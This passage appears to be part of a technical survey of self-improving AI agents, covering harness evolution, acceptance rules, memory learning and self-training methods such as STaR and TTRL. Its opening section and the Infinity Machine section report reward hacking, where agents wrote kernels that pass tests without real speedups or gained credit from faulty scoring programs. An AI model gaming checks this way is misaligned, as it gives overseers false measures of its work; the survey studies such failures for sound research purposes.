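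The fall is about nine cases out of 38. That is roughly twice its standard error if the cases are independent, but some probably involve the same kernel in different models. The gap between the final agent and the human-built one is about three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

The definition of a hack also covers kernels that suit the test but not real training, which can happen without any attempt to cheat. An agent could also lower its hack rate by finding fewer speedups, because a kernel that is no faster in the test never counts as a hack. The result is still encouraging because the grade did not measure hacking. Private scores penalize programs that do well only on the visible test, which may have encouraged habits that also help with kernels. The experiment does not identify which rewrites caused the fall in the hack rate.

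### The ignition test

An agent can be better at research without being better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues test for the second ability with what they call the ignition test. Like imp@k in Hyperagents, it measures the improver separately from the agent it produces. If each new agent were better than the last at improving its successors, progress could speed up instead of slowing down.

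The test used two groups of three runs, with 50 steps per run. Every run began with the agent from step 47 as the inner agent. The outer agent, which wrote the rewrites, was a copy of that same agent in one group and the human-built agent in the other.

The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent's group got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other group. Srikanth and colleagues do not conclude that either agent is the better improver.

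Three runs per group could hardly have settled the question. If σ is the standard deviation of the final grades among runs with the same outer agent, then

standard error of the difference between the groups = √(σ²/3 + σ²/3) ≈ 0.8σ.

A difference between the two agents would have to be about 1.6σ to reach two standard errors. A rank test would not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold even if all three runs of one agent had beaten all three of the other. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and in two of them one group holds the three best runs, so chance alone would produce this result 10 percent of the time.

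The final grades are also the scores used for selection. Testing each run's final agent on the outside benchmarks would give a better comparison, but Srikanth and colleagues considered this and the extra runs too expensive. The original run, which continued from the same agent, also ended near 0.78, so the tasks may have left little room for further gains. If so, even a much better improver would finish at about the same grade.

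The test does show that an agent from the loop can take over the outer role without an obvious loss. Wen's survey of the wider field also finds that systems can sometimes improve how they produce later updates, but that no study has yet established that self-improvement can reliably accelerate.

### Infinity Machine's acceptance rule

The Infinity Machine uses a more cautious rule for changes to itself. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes it as a research agent that one person can run with a laptop and a cloud account. Ganesan, an independent researcher, took the division between public and private scores from AIDE². The agent may propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes, but a program it cannot edit does the grading. That program tests each change on held-in and held-out tasks, although the results on both affect whether the change is accepted.

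| Condition | AIDE² | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The private grade must be the highest so far | Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 |
| Cost | Every agent has the same dollar budget per task | At most 1.5 times the incumbent's cost |
| Very large gains | Automatic acceptance | A person must review gains above 0.3 |

The 0.03 is a noise band, which stops the system from rejecting a useful change because its score came out slightly low by chance. The system can still accept a useless change, since a change needs no measurable gain to pass. The band is also a rough guess at the noise, since the held-in set has three tasks, the held-out set has two, and the system runs each task once.

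A sudden large gain may be a breakthrough or a scoring error like the one behind Sakana's 100-fold speedups. The human review lets a person check which it is before later versions build on it. But a fixed threshold misses exploits that produce smaller gains. In AIDE²'s main run, the grade rose by only 0.075 in total, so this rule would not have sent any accepted rewrite to a person.

In Ganesan's experiments, only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the gate. It added four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, such as not repeating failed searches. The held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at the maximum of 1.000, but the gate rejected the change because the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times as much. The system therefore made all its discoveries, including four new results on open problems in quantum information, with its original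 instructions. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

AIDE² would have tested the same advice under a fixed budget, so the new version could not have spent twice as much, and its extra experiments would have had to be worth the money. The Infinity Machine's rule instead lets an agent use more resources within a limit, which makes it harder to tell whether an improvement comes from a better method or from more computation.

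Private scores also failed to prevent some reward hacking in the Infinity Machine's research tasks. In one task, agents searched telescope data for planets, and a program checked their claims. Part of the private score depended on whether a claim correctly predicted later observations, which the agents could not see. But faulty rules in the program, which applied to both the public and private scores, still gave the agents credit for instrument glitches and large numbers of easily found double stars. When Ganesan tightened the program and rescored the same list of claims, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the private score from 77.5 to 21.75.

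## Evolved harnesses compared with repeated attempts at equal cost

AIDE² gave every agent the same budget per task and tested the results on benchmarks that were not used in the search. Many studies that evolve an agent's harness do neither. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to such studies.

The first objection is that harness evolution runs an agent on the same tasks many times and learns from the results, but researchers then compare the evolved harness with an agent that had one attempt. With the same amount of computing, that agent could have made several attempts at each task. Searches for better programs often fail to clearly beat this baseline of repeated attempts. The second objection is that the search often uses the same tasks and tests as the final report, so the harness may contain facts about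 those tasks.

### Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering

The objections apply to two well-known methods from early 2026. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to propose new harnesses and gives it a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier harness. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal. On text classification, the median candidate scored 50.0 when the agent could read the logs and about 35 when it saw only code and scores, with or without summaries.

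On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness scored 76.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. A hand-built harness that the search started from scored 74.7 percent, about 1.5 tasks fewer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the reported score, because holding some back would have weakened the search signal. Their other experiments used separate test tasks. On 200 new mathematics problems, an evolved harness that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while a standard lookup method raised it by 3.4.

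*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harness with a single shell tool. An agent edits the harness's prompts, tools, memory and other components, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The loop checks these predictions in the next round and reverts edits that did not work. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, but the agent predicted only 11 percent of the tasks that its edits broke.

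Over ten rounds, GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. Each round made at least two attempts at each of the 89 tasks, so the search used at least 1,780 attempts. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the final harness solved 75.6 percent and the first solved 75.2 percent, a difference of two tasks. The final harness also used 12 percent fewer tokens. It raised other models' scores by up to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks that the search had used.

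### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues started every method from the same harness with one shell tool and allowed five attempts per task.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement keeps the harness fixed and revises the solution after each attempt.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks, edits one shared harness in response to the results, and repeats.
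- Harness scaling does the same for each task separately, so every task gets its own harness.

If H_i is the harness in round i, the last two methods differ only in what the editing agent sees:

harness evolution: H_(i+1) = Edit(H_i, results on all tasks)

harness scaling: H_(i+1) for task x = Edit(H_i for task x, results on task x).

For harness evolution, the researchers used Lin and colleagues' method without its initial step of looking up published harnesses. The budget excludes the cost of editing the harness, which favours the two methods that change it. The methods could use the benchmark's tests to check attempts in one condition, but had to rely on the models' own judgement in the other.

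### Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Without tests, parallel sampling averaged 72.3 percent across three models, and harness evolution averaged 67.4 percent. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which changing the harness worked best. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed, while the other columns count only the method's final result.

| Method | Without tests | With tests | With tests, any attempt |
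|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, first harness | 69.9 | 69.9 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 83.1 | 90.4 |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 73.0 | 83.2 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 83.1 | 89.9 |

If two methods get different results on a fifth of the 89 tasks, the difference between their scores in a single comparison has a standard error of 4.7 points. Without tests, the differences among the four methods could therefore be due to chance, including harness scaling's lead. With tests, harness evolution is clearly behind, but parallel sampling can use the tests to pick a passing attempt on each task, while the evolved harness has to succeed in one attempt. Outside a benchmark, an agent rarely has such tests for its task.

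The results were similar with ten attempts per task. Without tests, parallel sampling and harness scaling both scored 73.6 with Opus, and harness evolution scored 71.9.

To test the second objection, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the version that did best on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The score rose by 1.2 points with Opus, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2 percent before and after. With 34 test tasks, the standard error for one model is about 8 points if the agent attempts each task once. Repeating the attempts and using three models reduce the uncertainty, but the experiment could still have missed a gain of a few points.

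Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits contain shortcuts for particular tasks. Their logs show this clearly for harness scaling, where the agent recorded details such as the exact version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in one dataset. Such notes saved time on tasks the agent could nearly solve without them, but rarely helped with the hardest ones. Edits to the shared harness were often more general, such as reminders to produce some output before time ran out. Memorized facts may therefore not fully explain why harness evolution failed to help on new tasks.

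The researchers offer two other explanations. Current models already solve most of Terminal-Bench, so the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning. The harness may also matter little for these tasks, since a model needs only a shell and a short prompt for most of the ones it can solve.

### Games in which adapting the harness won

If this is right, changing the harness should help more on unfamiliar tasks that need special tools and give detailed feedback. Wang and colleagues tested this on two sets of games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by playing it. The score for a level is

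min(1.15, (human's actions / agent's actions)²),

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 0.25. EdgeBench includes long strategy and simulation games. In both, the agent could improve its harness while it worked on a single game, and the comparison was sequential refinement with a fixed harness.

| Games and model | Fixed harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
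| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

The adapted harness's relative gain was about 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 11 percent on EdgeBench. The ARC-AGI-3 result is strong because the adapted harness scored higher in 19 of the 25 games with Opus and in 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra. EdgeBench had only five games, and the adapted harness scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons.

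Much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from tools the agents wrote for themselves. When Opus could edit only its written memory, it scored 59.3. When it could edit the full harness, it wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write a tool for comparing symbols, it cleared all six in 256 actions.

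A game is long enough for a tool written early to save more work than it took to write. However, the budgets were only partly equal. ARC-AGI-3 allowed 2,000 game actions but did not limit the agent's reasoning or use of its own tools, so the adapted harness may have used more computation.

### Whether reuse repays the search

Supporters of harness evolution can reply that a search is a one-time cost, whereas parallel sampling costs extra on every new task. Suppose a search makes K attempts at each of n tasks. Its harness then needs one attempt per new task, while parallel sampling needs K. The total costs are equal after

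m = nK / (K − 1)

new tasks. With 45 tasks and five rounds, that is only about 56. Real searches can take longer to pay off. In *MESH-Harness* (2026), a search and test together cost $166.61, and the test alone cost $1.98. If five plain attempts cost five times as much as one attempt with the evolved harness, the search pays for itself after about 21 test sets' worth of tasks. Cheaper searches would shorten this. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) cut the search cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 67 to 80 percent, with similar results, by testing each candidate on fewer tasks.

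But reusing a harness is worthwhile only if it helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues' experiment with separate tasks tested this directly and found no benefit on average. The search ran for only five or ten rounds, so a longer one might still produce a benefit.

Other experiments did find gains on new tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness with Meta-Harness, then made up to 128 attempts at each test task. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges, the evolved harness raised the success rate of single attempts by 25 percentage points. When both the original and evolved harnesses had 64 attempts per task, the share of tasks solved at least once was only 3 points higher with the evolved one. The evolved harness therefore mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could also solve through repeated attempts. Repeated attempts are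 useful only with a way to recognize the right answer, which the evolved harness does not need.

Repeated attempts cannot easily fix a fault that recurs every time. On one question about a film, the original harness used the question itself as its second search query and missed the necessary article in all 128 attempts. The evolved harness searched instead for the linking subject it had just identified, found the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

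Kim and colleagues applied their evolved classification harness to three new datasets. In single attempts, it succeeded slightly more often than the original harness on two of them, but with 64 attempts, the share of tasks it solved was 6 to 11 percentage points lower on all three. One of its prompts allowed several labels per answer, which suited criminal charges but not customer messages that need exactly one.

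### Evo-Bench and larger search budgets

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from longer searches. The benchmark has 160 tasks for improving a harness and 448 different ones for the final test, covering web research, office work and general assistance. Nine models each had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds to improve a harness that began with little more than a shell. The agent using the harness always ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

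The best harness, built by GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the test score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a combination of human-built harnesses. Most of the gain came from web research, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5 after GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching and reading web pages. The score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points.

Final scores also rose with each increase in the time budget for both models that Huang and colleagues tested at 24, 36 and 48 hours. Each setting had only one run, and longer runs also had more rounds. However, some models found a good harness early in a run and then made it worse in later rounds.

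These gains are probably larger than an operator would see on ordinary tasks, because of how the tasks were selected. To build Evo-Bench, Huang and colleagues tried 12 evolved harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks, then favoured tasks on which the better harnesses did better. This makes the benchmark useful for ranking models by their ability to improve a harness, but less useful for estimating how often harnesses matter. It also doesn't compare evolved harnesses with repeated attempts at the same cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's edits alone cost over $500, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 for under $40.

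### Learning through written memory

Some agents skip the separate search and add notes to their memory after each task. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a paper from a team at Salesforce, tested two such methods with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks. Without memory, the agent solved 54.8 percent of the tasks. With ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from successes and failures, it solved 56.3 percent in the benchmark's usual order, a gain of 1.5 points that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent scored on average 4.5 points lower than without memory.

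The usual order starts with easier tasks, on which the agent succeeds about 75 percent of the time, so its first notes tend to come from successes. Users can't be expected to send their requests in that order. The agent also reuses bad notes. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance with a formula and happened to be right. It saved this as a strategy and kept using it on later tasks.

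The memory also held advice to use programming interfaces that the agent did not have. The loss shrank by 31 percent when the note-writing model was given information about what the agent could do, how the benchmark graded answers and which actions had failed. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

### No kind of text wins on every benchmark

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) compared several kinds of text that an agent can learn and reuse. Their method, RSEA, evolves a general strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. The table shows the percentage of household tasks (ALFWorld) and customer-service tasks (τ-bench) that the agent solved, and its average score out of 1 for online shopping (WebShop).

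| Text added to the agent's prompt | ALFWorld | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 41.7 | 0.429 |
| GEPA prompt | 63.9 | 41.7 | 0.415 |
| Workflows from successful attempts | 65.4 | 51.7 | 0.460 |
| Playbook that only grows | 66.9 | 40.0 | 0.453 |
| Cheatsheet rewritten during use | 70.7 | 36.7 | 0.136 |
| RSEA | 69.3 | 40.0 | 0.437 |

The cheatsheet had the highest score on household tasks and by far the lowest on shopping. Workflows did best on the other two benchmarks but slightly lowered the score in the Salesforce experiments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that written strategies help most when a weak model lacks a procedure, and least when detailed tool instructions already supply one.

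RSEA replaces its best text only if a new version scores strictly higher on separate validation tasks. On shopping, no version did, so the agent kept its original prompt and avoided the cheatsheet's collapse. On household tasks, using separate validation tasks made the reported score more reliable without clearly improving the text. When RSEA selected on the tasks it had learned from, it scored 100 percent on those tasks but 66.7 percent on the test. With separate validation tasks, it scored 67.3 percent on the test.

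On the household tasks, an agent that had no evolved text but reflected on its failures and tried again solved 76.4 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for RSEA in one attempt. Adding RSEA's text to the retrying agent raised its score to 79.4 percent, but the extra 3 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

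## Self-training: changing weights with a model's own answers

Self-training changes a model's weights, which evolving a harness leaves fixed. It repeats three steps. The model generates answers, a filter decides which ones to keep or reward, and a training step makes the model more likely to produce answers like those. The training step uses the answers to calculate how each weight should change, instead of trying random changes.

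The filter checks only the model's answers. Many self-training methods have no rule for accepting or rejecting the new weights, so whatever weights the training step produces replace the current ones.

### AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent rule

AlphaGo Zero, an early and very successful self-training system that DeepMind presented in 2017, did test its new weights. It started from random weights and learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. A search used these estimates to look ahead and usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind (2017) described a cycle in which the updated network rejoins the search to form a slightly stronger player, whose games then train the next network.

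AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, uses the same kind of training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the error that training reduces at each position. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it is

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a).

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move a, the network gives a probability p(a) and the search gives a probability π(a). Training therefore pulls the network towards the actual results and the search's better moves.

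After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's new network played 400 games against the best one so far. The new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55 percent. Between equally strong networks, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold was two standard errors above 50 percent. An equally strong network would pass about 2 percent of the time, and a slightly better one, with a true win rate of 52 percent, only about 10 percent of the time.

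A rule this strict can permanently discard small improvements in a prompt loop. But AlphaGo Zero kept training the network after it failed the test, so small gains could add up until a later version passed.

AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with its latest network. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The test was therefore not essential, but the match does not measure what it contributed because the two programs also differed in other ways.

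### Known answers: STaR

The rules of Go determine who has won, but a language model's answers must be checked another way. *STaR*, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), compares them with known answers. It starts with a large set of questions and answers but only about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round works as follows.

1. The model reads the examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for every question.
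2. The filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the right answer as a hint and tries again. The filter keeps the new reasoning if it ends in the right answer, and the training data leaves out the hint.
4. The original model trains on everything the filter kept. The result writes the reasoning for the next round.

Without step 3, progress stops once the model solves no new questions, because failures aren't used for training. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the hint "grocery cart", a model can reason backwards that the answer must be a place where groceries sit before payment. Training restarts from the original model each round to avoid overfitting.

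Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With STaR, the model reached 72.5 percent accuracy, compared with 36.6 percent when it only saw worked examples and 60.0 percent when it trained on answers without reasoning. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0 percent. The researchers reported the best result of each run, which may slightly overstate STaR's accuracy but can't account for its 12.5-point lead over training on answers without reasoning.

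With five choices per question, a random guess passes the filter one time in five. Reasoning written with the hint may only justify an answer the model already has. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Majority vote: TTRL

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, trains a model without known correct answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared with, then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

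TTRL trains a model on the test questions without showing it the answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent and that of Qwen3-8B from 26.9 to 46.7 percent. Gains were smaller on graduate-level science questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points there. These scores are all on questions the models had practised, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on mathematics sets it had not practised, so it did not just settle on fixed answers.

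*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may fail to show which answer is most common. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers to a question are right, 30 percent share one mistake and the rest are all different. With 64 attempts, the right answer wins the vote about five times in six, and more attempts would make it win almost always. If the shares are reversed, the mistake wins just as often, and more attempts make the wrong label more likely.

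Training can then reinforce the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common, so it wins later votes by a larger margin.

### Teachers and self-written training data

A stronger model can write the solutions instead, and a filter can still keep only those that reach the known answer. This is distillation rather than self-training, and a useful comparison, because the new information comes from another model.

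*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. The model trains on this data and is then tested, and its score is the reward for writing the data. Because SEAL judges training data by how well the resulting weights perform, each reward requires a separate training run. STaR and TTRL judge only the model's answers.

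SEAL also has a problem with forgetting, because training on new material can erase what the model learned from earlier updates. A reward based only on performance on the new material doesn't penalize such losses.

### Mutating the training questions

STaR and TTRL need a supply of suitable questions. R-Zero (2025) generates them by training one model, the challenger, to write questions that are hard for another model, the solver. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) replaces the challenger's training with mutation. In its method, DEO, a model with fixed weights writes 2,000 mathematics questions per round and proposes up to five successive changes to each. It can generalize a question, add interacting conditions, reverse the problem, ask for a different quantity or replace a concept with its mathematical counterpart.

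The solver answers each version nine times. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the question's score is

score = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|.

A question on which all nine attempts agree scores 0, and one on which five agree scores 0.89. DEO replaces the old version with the new one with probability

min(1, e^((new score − old score) / 0.1)).

It therefore always accepts a version that scores at least as well, and about 11 percent of the time it accepts one that scores 0.22 lower. The full rule also penalizes questions that resemble others in the pool. In one example, a question about the remainder of a large power became one about the smallest power that leaves a remainder of 1, and the score rose from 0 to 0.89.

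DEO then keeps the questions on which three to seven of the nine attempts agree and trains the solver on them, using the majority answer as the label. With the 4-billion-parameter model, mutation raised the share of questions in this range from 51 to 69 percent. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
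| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 43.6 | 46.5 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, no mutation | 43.6 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, DEO | 43.6 | 45.1 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 44.1 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no mutation | 44.1 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DEO | 44.1 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

DEO took less than half as long as R-Zero and ended slightly ahead with both models. The benefit of mutation is less certain, because half of its final 1.9-point lead with the smaller model comes from a net gain of two AIME questions out of 60.

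### When self-made labels get worse

With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero and the version without mutation lost about two points in round 3, and DEO stopped improving. Bad labels are a plausible cause. These loops favor questions on which the solver's answers vary, and its majority answer is least reliable on those questions. An ambiguous question can also look like a hard one. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the majority answers were right, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

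In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a majority vote as the reward, as in TTRL. Their training questions had known answers, so they could check whether the majority was right. They repeated the experiment three times. In one run, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 77 percent in the first round to 74 in the second and 50 in the third.

In another run, the share of correct labels rose from 78 to 85 percent between the first two rounds, while the share of test responses that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly. All three runs ended in this kind of collapse, after one, two or three rounds. An operator therefore can't use label accuracy to decide when to stop.

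The collapse may be specific to these training settings. The same method worked on an easier set of problems with a shorter length limit, and Xu and colleagues did not try smaller training steps.

### A frozen copy as a control

*Phantom Gains* mainly examines which individual problems a model gains and loses. An average can hide this, since a model that gains 20 problems and loses 15 looks the same as one that gains 5 and loses none. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each, using several of the filters described above. Before training and after each round, they drew 128 answers to every test problem. They also ran the same tests on a frozen copy of the untrained model, so any problem that copy appears to gain or lose is a measurement error.

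Their ledger records each problem as solved or unsolved. With k answers per problem, the cut-offs are

½ ± 2 · √(1/(4k)),

which gives about 41 and 59 percent when k is 128. After the starting measurement, a problem counts as solved at 59 percent or above and as unsolved below 41 percent. In between, it keeps its previous status. A problem that starts at 55 percent counts as solved, still does at 45 percent, and counts as lost at 38 percent. The gap between the cut-offs prevents most small fluctuations from registering as changes.

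Many before-and-after comparisons use a single answer per problem, with settings meant to make the model answer the same way every time. When Xu and colleagues did this with the frozen copy on 200 problems, the copy seemed to learn to solve 6 and lose the ability to solve 9. When they used 128 answers per problem, they found no gains and one loss.

Most of these false changes came from servers processing requests in batches. Batching slightly alters how numbers are rounded, which can make the model pick a different word when two are almost equally likely, and that can change the rest of the answer. On one geometry problem, two answers from the untrained model were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged, with one reaching the correct 180 degrees and the other 120. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4 out of 200.

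Claims that a model has learned to solve new problems are even less reliable. A common test counts the problems that the trained model solves at least once but the original model never solves in a fixed number of attempts. On AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, the frozen copy failed 25 problems in all 128 attempts. When Xu and colleagues tested the same copy again, it solved 7 of the 25, each exactly once.

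A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts, and a 47 percent chance of at least one success in the next 128.

Requiring two successes removed all seven false discoveries but did not make the test reliable. Each method's starting measurement was of the same untrained model, so Xu and colleagues already had 11 measurements of that model, which they could compare in 110 ordered pairs. On average, the untrained model still appeared in the second measurement of a pair to gain 5.8 percent of the problems it had never solved in the first. With only four measurements, the estimate of this error rate could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on which four were used.

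To address this, they pooled the 11 tests of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each trained model solved the problem more often. They also left out each of the 11 tests in turn and treated it as a test of a trained model, and the method found no improvements in any of them.

### Problems gained and lost

The teacher in this experiment was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and the filter kept only its solutions that reached the known answer. All the methods took their training problems from the same pool. The table shows on how many of the 60 AIME problems each method improved the model's results. A problem counts as "rarely solved" if the untrained model solved it at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

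| Method | Change in accuracy, by run, in points | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 | Other problems improved, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Majority vote, training on the winning answers | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Teacher | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |

The teacher improved 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems, while self-training improved 0 to 2. The teacher produced larger gains everywhere, but its advantage on the rarely solved problems was greater than expected from its overall gain. The model trained with a vote as its reward had collapsed before this test, so its counts may be too low.

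Across all runs, the teacher improved results on five of the ten problems the untrained model never solved, and self-training improved results on two. This difference could be due to chance.

The untrained model reliably solved only eight of the AIME problems, so AIME could not show many losses. To measure losses, Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. Training with STaR gained 149 of these and lost 106, and the model's average accuracy rose from 55.0 to 60.6 percent. Training on majority answers gained 145 and lost 88. An untrained copy measured the same number of times typically appeared to gain 10 and lose 8.

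More than half of the losses from each self-training method exceeded 23.4 percentage points, the largest change in any problem's success rate across comparisons of the frozen copy. One problem asked for the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The untrained model got it right in 104 of 128 attempts, but after training on majority answers, the model succeeded only 8 times. In one of its wrong answers, it wrote the binary number correctly but counted six ones instead of five.

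These counts overstate how often self-training damages ordinary performance, because the researchers picked problems on which changes were likely. On the 200 problems from a standard benchmark, STaR lost one and majority-vote training lost two. The balance of gains and losses also depended on luck. In three runs on 175 of the medium-difficulty problems, majority-vote training gained 20, 19 and 18 problems and lost 11, 29 and 24, respectively.

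The student that learned from the teacher appeared to lose the ability to solve 177 problems, but it had also copied the teacher's long-winded style. After one round, 65 percent of its answers hit the length limit, up from 17 percent, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 66 to 85 percent. Xu and colleagues therefore excluded its losses, so the experiment can't show whether self-training does more damage than learning from a teacher.

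### Does self-training only sharpen existing abilities?

Some researchers argue that self-training only sharpens a model, meaning that it raises the probability of answers the model could already produce. In one example, the problem was to find how many marbles to remove from three players' combined collection so that the rest form piles of ten. The untrained model solved it in 24 of 128 attempts, and the model trained with STaR solved it in all 128. Sharpening is useful because most users ask a question once. Evolved harnesses had a similar effect when the task was predicting criminal charges.

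The AIME results support this view. Self-training rarely helped with problems the untrained model almost never solved. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, no self-trained model succeeded more than once in 128 attempts. The test would probably have detected a true success rate of 2.4 percent or more, so any new ability to solve them was very weak. Xu and colleagues also cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than their original versions when both had many attempts.

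Deng and colleagues prove that an idealized version of DEO moves the accuracy of single answers towards the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. The proof assumes conditions under which the model's most common answer to each question stays the same, so other outcomes are still possible in practice.

TTRL is evidence against the strict version of the view, in which a trained model cannot be more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could exceed that accuracy. In one run, the accuracy of both single answers and majority votes rose throughout training, so on some questions a right answer must have replaced a wrong one as the most common. This result is still consistent with a looser version of the view, because the starting model may have given those right answers occasionally.

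AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case of a system that far exceeded its starting abilities. It began by playing random moves and eventually beat the strongest earlier Go programs. But its search found better moves than its network proposed, and the rules of the game determined who won. A majority vote among a model's own answers provides neither a search of this kind nor a reliable outside check. The sharpening argument is therefore strongest for methods that get information only from the model itself, and weaker for methods that have either of these.

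Even for language models, *Phantom Gains* tested only a narrow range of self-training. The three rounds trained a small set of added weights for about 270 steps in total. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that longer training can produce new abilities. All the trained models came from one model family, and the result for rarely solved problems is based on 22 problems from one competition. The training problems were also much easier than AIME. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on what it can already solve has little chance to learn harder problems, and that their results do not cover methods that generate their own questions.

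## Evolution strategies and model merging: changing weights without gradients

Self-training calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the probability of the chosen answers. An evolution strategy (ES) changes the weights without a gradient. It adds random noise to the weights to make several slightly different copies of a model and scores each copy on some tasks. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

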